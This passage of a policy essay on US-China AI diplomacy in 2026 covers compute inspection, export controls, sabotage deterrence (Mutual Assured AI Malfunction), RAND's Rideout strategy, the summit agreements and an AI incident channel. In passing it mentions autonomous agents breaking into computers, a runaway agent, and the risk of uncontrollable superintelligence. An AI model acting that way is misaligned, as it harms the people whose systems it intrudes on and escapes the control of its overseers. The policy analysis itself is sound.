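Large data centres are hard to hide because they use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors could compare the number of chips with the work the owner reports. It is much harder to see what the chips are doing. The same hardware can answer customers' questions in the morning and run experiments at night, and a new training method may fit in a small file. Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets, which gives both governments a reason to keep them out.

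Inspection only has to catch a serious violation before the violator gains too much from it. If inspectors have a 20 percent chance each month of noticing a secret project, and the project needs six months to produce a dangerous lead, they have about a 74 percent chance of finding it in time. If faster research cuts the six months to two, their chance falls to 36 percent. An agreement is therefore easier to check before self-improvement speeds up than afterwards.

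American compute would be easier to inspect than China's, because it is concentrated in huge clusters while China's is more scattered and partly abroad. The US government might reasonably object to a treaty on these grounds.

Export controls complicate this further, because the United States already restricts China's compute without its consent. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese companies using advanced American chips through foreign data centres. Shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences, though companies based in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing threatened countermeasures. China would probably want relief from such rules before it accepted a formal cap. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*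 lists the controls among the questions the talks need to address, along with open-source models and Chinese access to American models.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a system that relies on fear of sabotage instead of consent. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only if everything else failed. Expecting this response should deter every state from trying.

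A rival has two motives for carrying out the threat, because it could suffer whether the project's owner controlled the superintelligence or lost control of it. VOA reports that Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

The main objection is that this arrangement could cause the war it is supposed to prevent. The states would need a red line, and "close to superintelligence" is even harder to define than a frontier model. Accidents add to the risk. The Tsinghua scholar quoted by AI Safety in China warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. That mistake would be easy to make if both countries were already sabotaging each other in secret.

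Defenders can reply that no state has to sign an agreement or trust another. States already spy on and hack each other, so the threat of sabotage exists whether or not a government adopts it as policy, and clear warnings might make it less dangerous. This is a fair point about small acts of sabotage, but it is less reassuring about bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centres.

The software loop is also more exposed to the threat, because a few giant clusters are obvious targets, whereas an embodied loop might involve robots in hundreds of factories. A state on the embodied route would be harder to stop and might see less reason to stop voluntarily.

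### Surviving whoever leads

RAND's Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave later leaders with as many options as possible. It does not try to win the race or restrict its pace. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that helped to stabilise the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to develop a more resilient AI industry and ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons.

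This approach needs no treaty or definition of AGI, and it would be useful whether America came first or second. It might also help a racing state become an exploring one by making second place more tolerable.

However, sturdier data centres do not help control the AI inside them. If the main danger is an uncontrollable superintelligence, the strategy leaves much of the risk in place because it does not change the pace of development. Defences designed today could also be useless against weapons that a superintelligence invents, although those weapons would take time to build and deploy, and a prepared defender could use that time.

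Rideout also weakens deterrence by sabotage, because the threat is less effective against a resilient AI industry, so a government can't rely fully on both. It could combine Rideout with pacing, though, because a country that can tolerate second place can risk more of its lead for the sake of safety.

### The talks so far

American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

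In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel on AI did not continue under the next American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. By then, the two leading AI powers had gone two years without an official dialogue on AI, as Xiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

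The new dialogue is part of the trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry says the two sides have held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. American officials had complaints as well as shared worries. ThePrint reports that they wanted to raise the alleged distillation of American models and the prospect of a Chinese model as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos.

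After Xi's visit to Washington in late September, both governments announced the dialogue, a further exchange in or by November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their texts side by side. The two are nearly identical except for the dialogue's name, which the White House gives as the Super Intelligence Dialogue and China as the AI Dialogue. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

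On 10 November Bessent outlined what he expected from the next round. The two countries would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and would alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

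Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. According to China's account, Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account also mentions plans for an action plan covering the relationship as a whole (The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026)). The American account came mostly from interviews and a press conference. Trump said the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", Frudd reports. He also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". At the press conference, he said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad and suggested that chip exports had helped other countries catch up, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

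### A promise about war that nobody has written down

The next day, Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

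That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's published account refers to human control in general and mentions no limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the operation were enough, one person could approve a plan and then let machines choose the targets.

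Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would still be involved, so the promise would technically be kept. Udinmwen (2026) observes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

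### What would set off the incident channel?

The incident channel is the most practical result of the 2026 summits, but it is unclear which incidents would qualify, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* give different answers. Triolo would expect a warning when an autonomous agent broke into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings is thinking of incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but might not meet Chan's.

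A self-improvement loop that worked as its owner intended would meet neither condition, however quickly it increased the owner's lead. The channel could reduce the danger of accidents and misunderstandings, but it wouldn't reveal a race.

Triolo adds that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reports that the American companies' accord with the White House is voluntary, although the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

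| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Operating, with one session held by late September | Whether the session due by the end of November took place, or the summit replaced it |
| Incident channel | Both governments have agreed to it | Whether it works yet, and what would trigger a warning |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent announced it as an expectation | What each side would share |
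| "Joint guardrails" | Trump announced them after Shenzhen | What they are |
| Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent reported an oral understanding | What counts as involvement, and which actions are major |
| Human control of nuclear launch decisions | Biden and Xi affirmed it in 2024 | How either side could check |

The list contains no limits on compute, frontier models or self-improvement. Trump and Xi may meet once more in 2026, at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi plans to attend (AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)).

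### Do different goals make a deal easier?

In ordinary bargaining, it helps if two sides want different things, because each can give up what it values less. Suppose Beijing values better chips for its factories and hospitals at 8, and the freedom to train frontier models without limits at 4. Washington loses 5 by selling the chips but gains 7 if China accepts limits on training. A swap would then leave Beijing better off by 4 and Washington by 2.

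The swap fails if Beijing wants to keep up with the United States at the frontier and values that freedom at 9. It also fails if Washington can't tell a chip that runs a factory from one that trains a model. The United States is moving away from such a trade, since it is tightening China's access to chips while asking for cooperation on safety.

The form of a limit matters too. Imagine that both countries advance at the same speed and the United States is seven months ahead:

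- If both stop today, the United States keeps its advantage for as long as the agreement lasts.
- If both go at half speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China now needs 14 months to cover it.
- If both accept a ceiling that American laboratories will reach in two months, China reaches it in nine and the gap disappears.

A leader that is racing will prefer the first two, and a follower that wants parity will accept only the third. A follower content to come second could accept any of them, so Beijing's response to a serious offer would show a good deal about whether it is only exploring. But a refusal wouldn't prove that it was racing to be first, because a country can object to permanent inferiority without wanting supremacy.

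Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the United States and China can agree on. According to VOA, he argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. Beijing therefore has little reason to want a freeze, and a common ceiling doesn't appeal to Washington because it wants to "stay ahead", as Bessent put it.

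Different goals therefore help mainly with narrow agreements, which let each side keep pursuing what it most wants. A racing state can report a runaway agent and keep racing, and an exploring state can report one without setting itself a deadline. Limits on frontier AI are harder to agree on because they would require the United States to let China catch up or China to accept staying behind. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant in seven years of unofficial talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University says the talks have rested on mutual interest without mutual trust. Mutual interest may be enough for a hotline, but a limit on training would also need inspectors.
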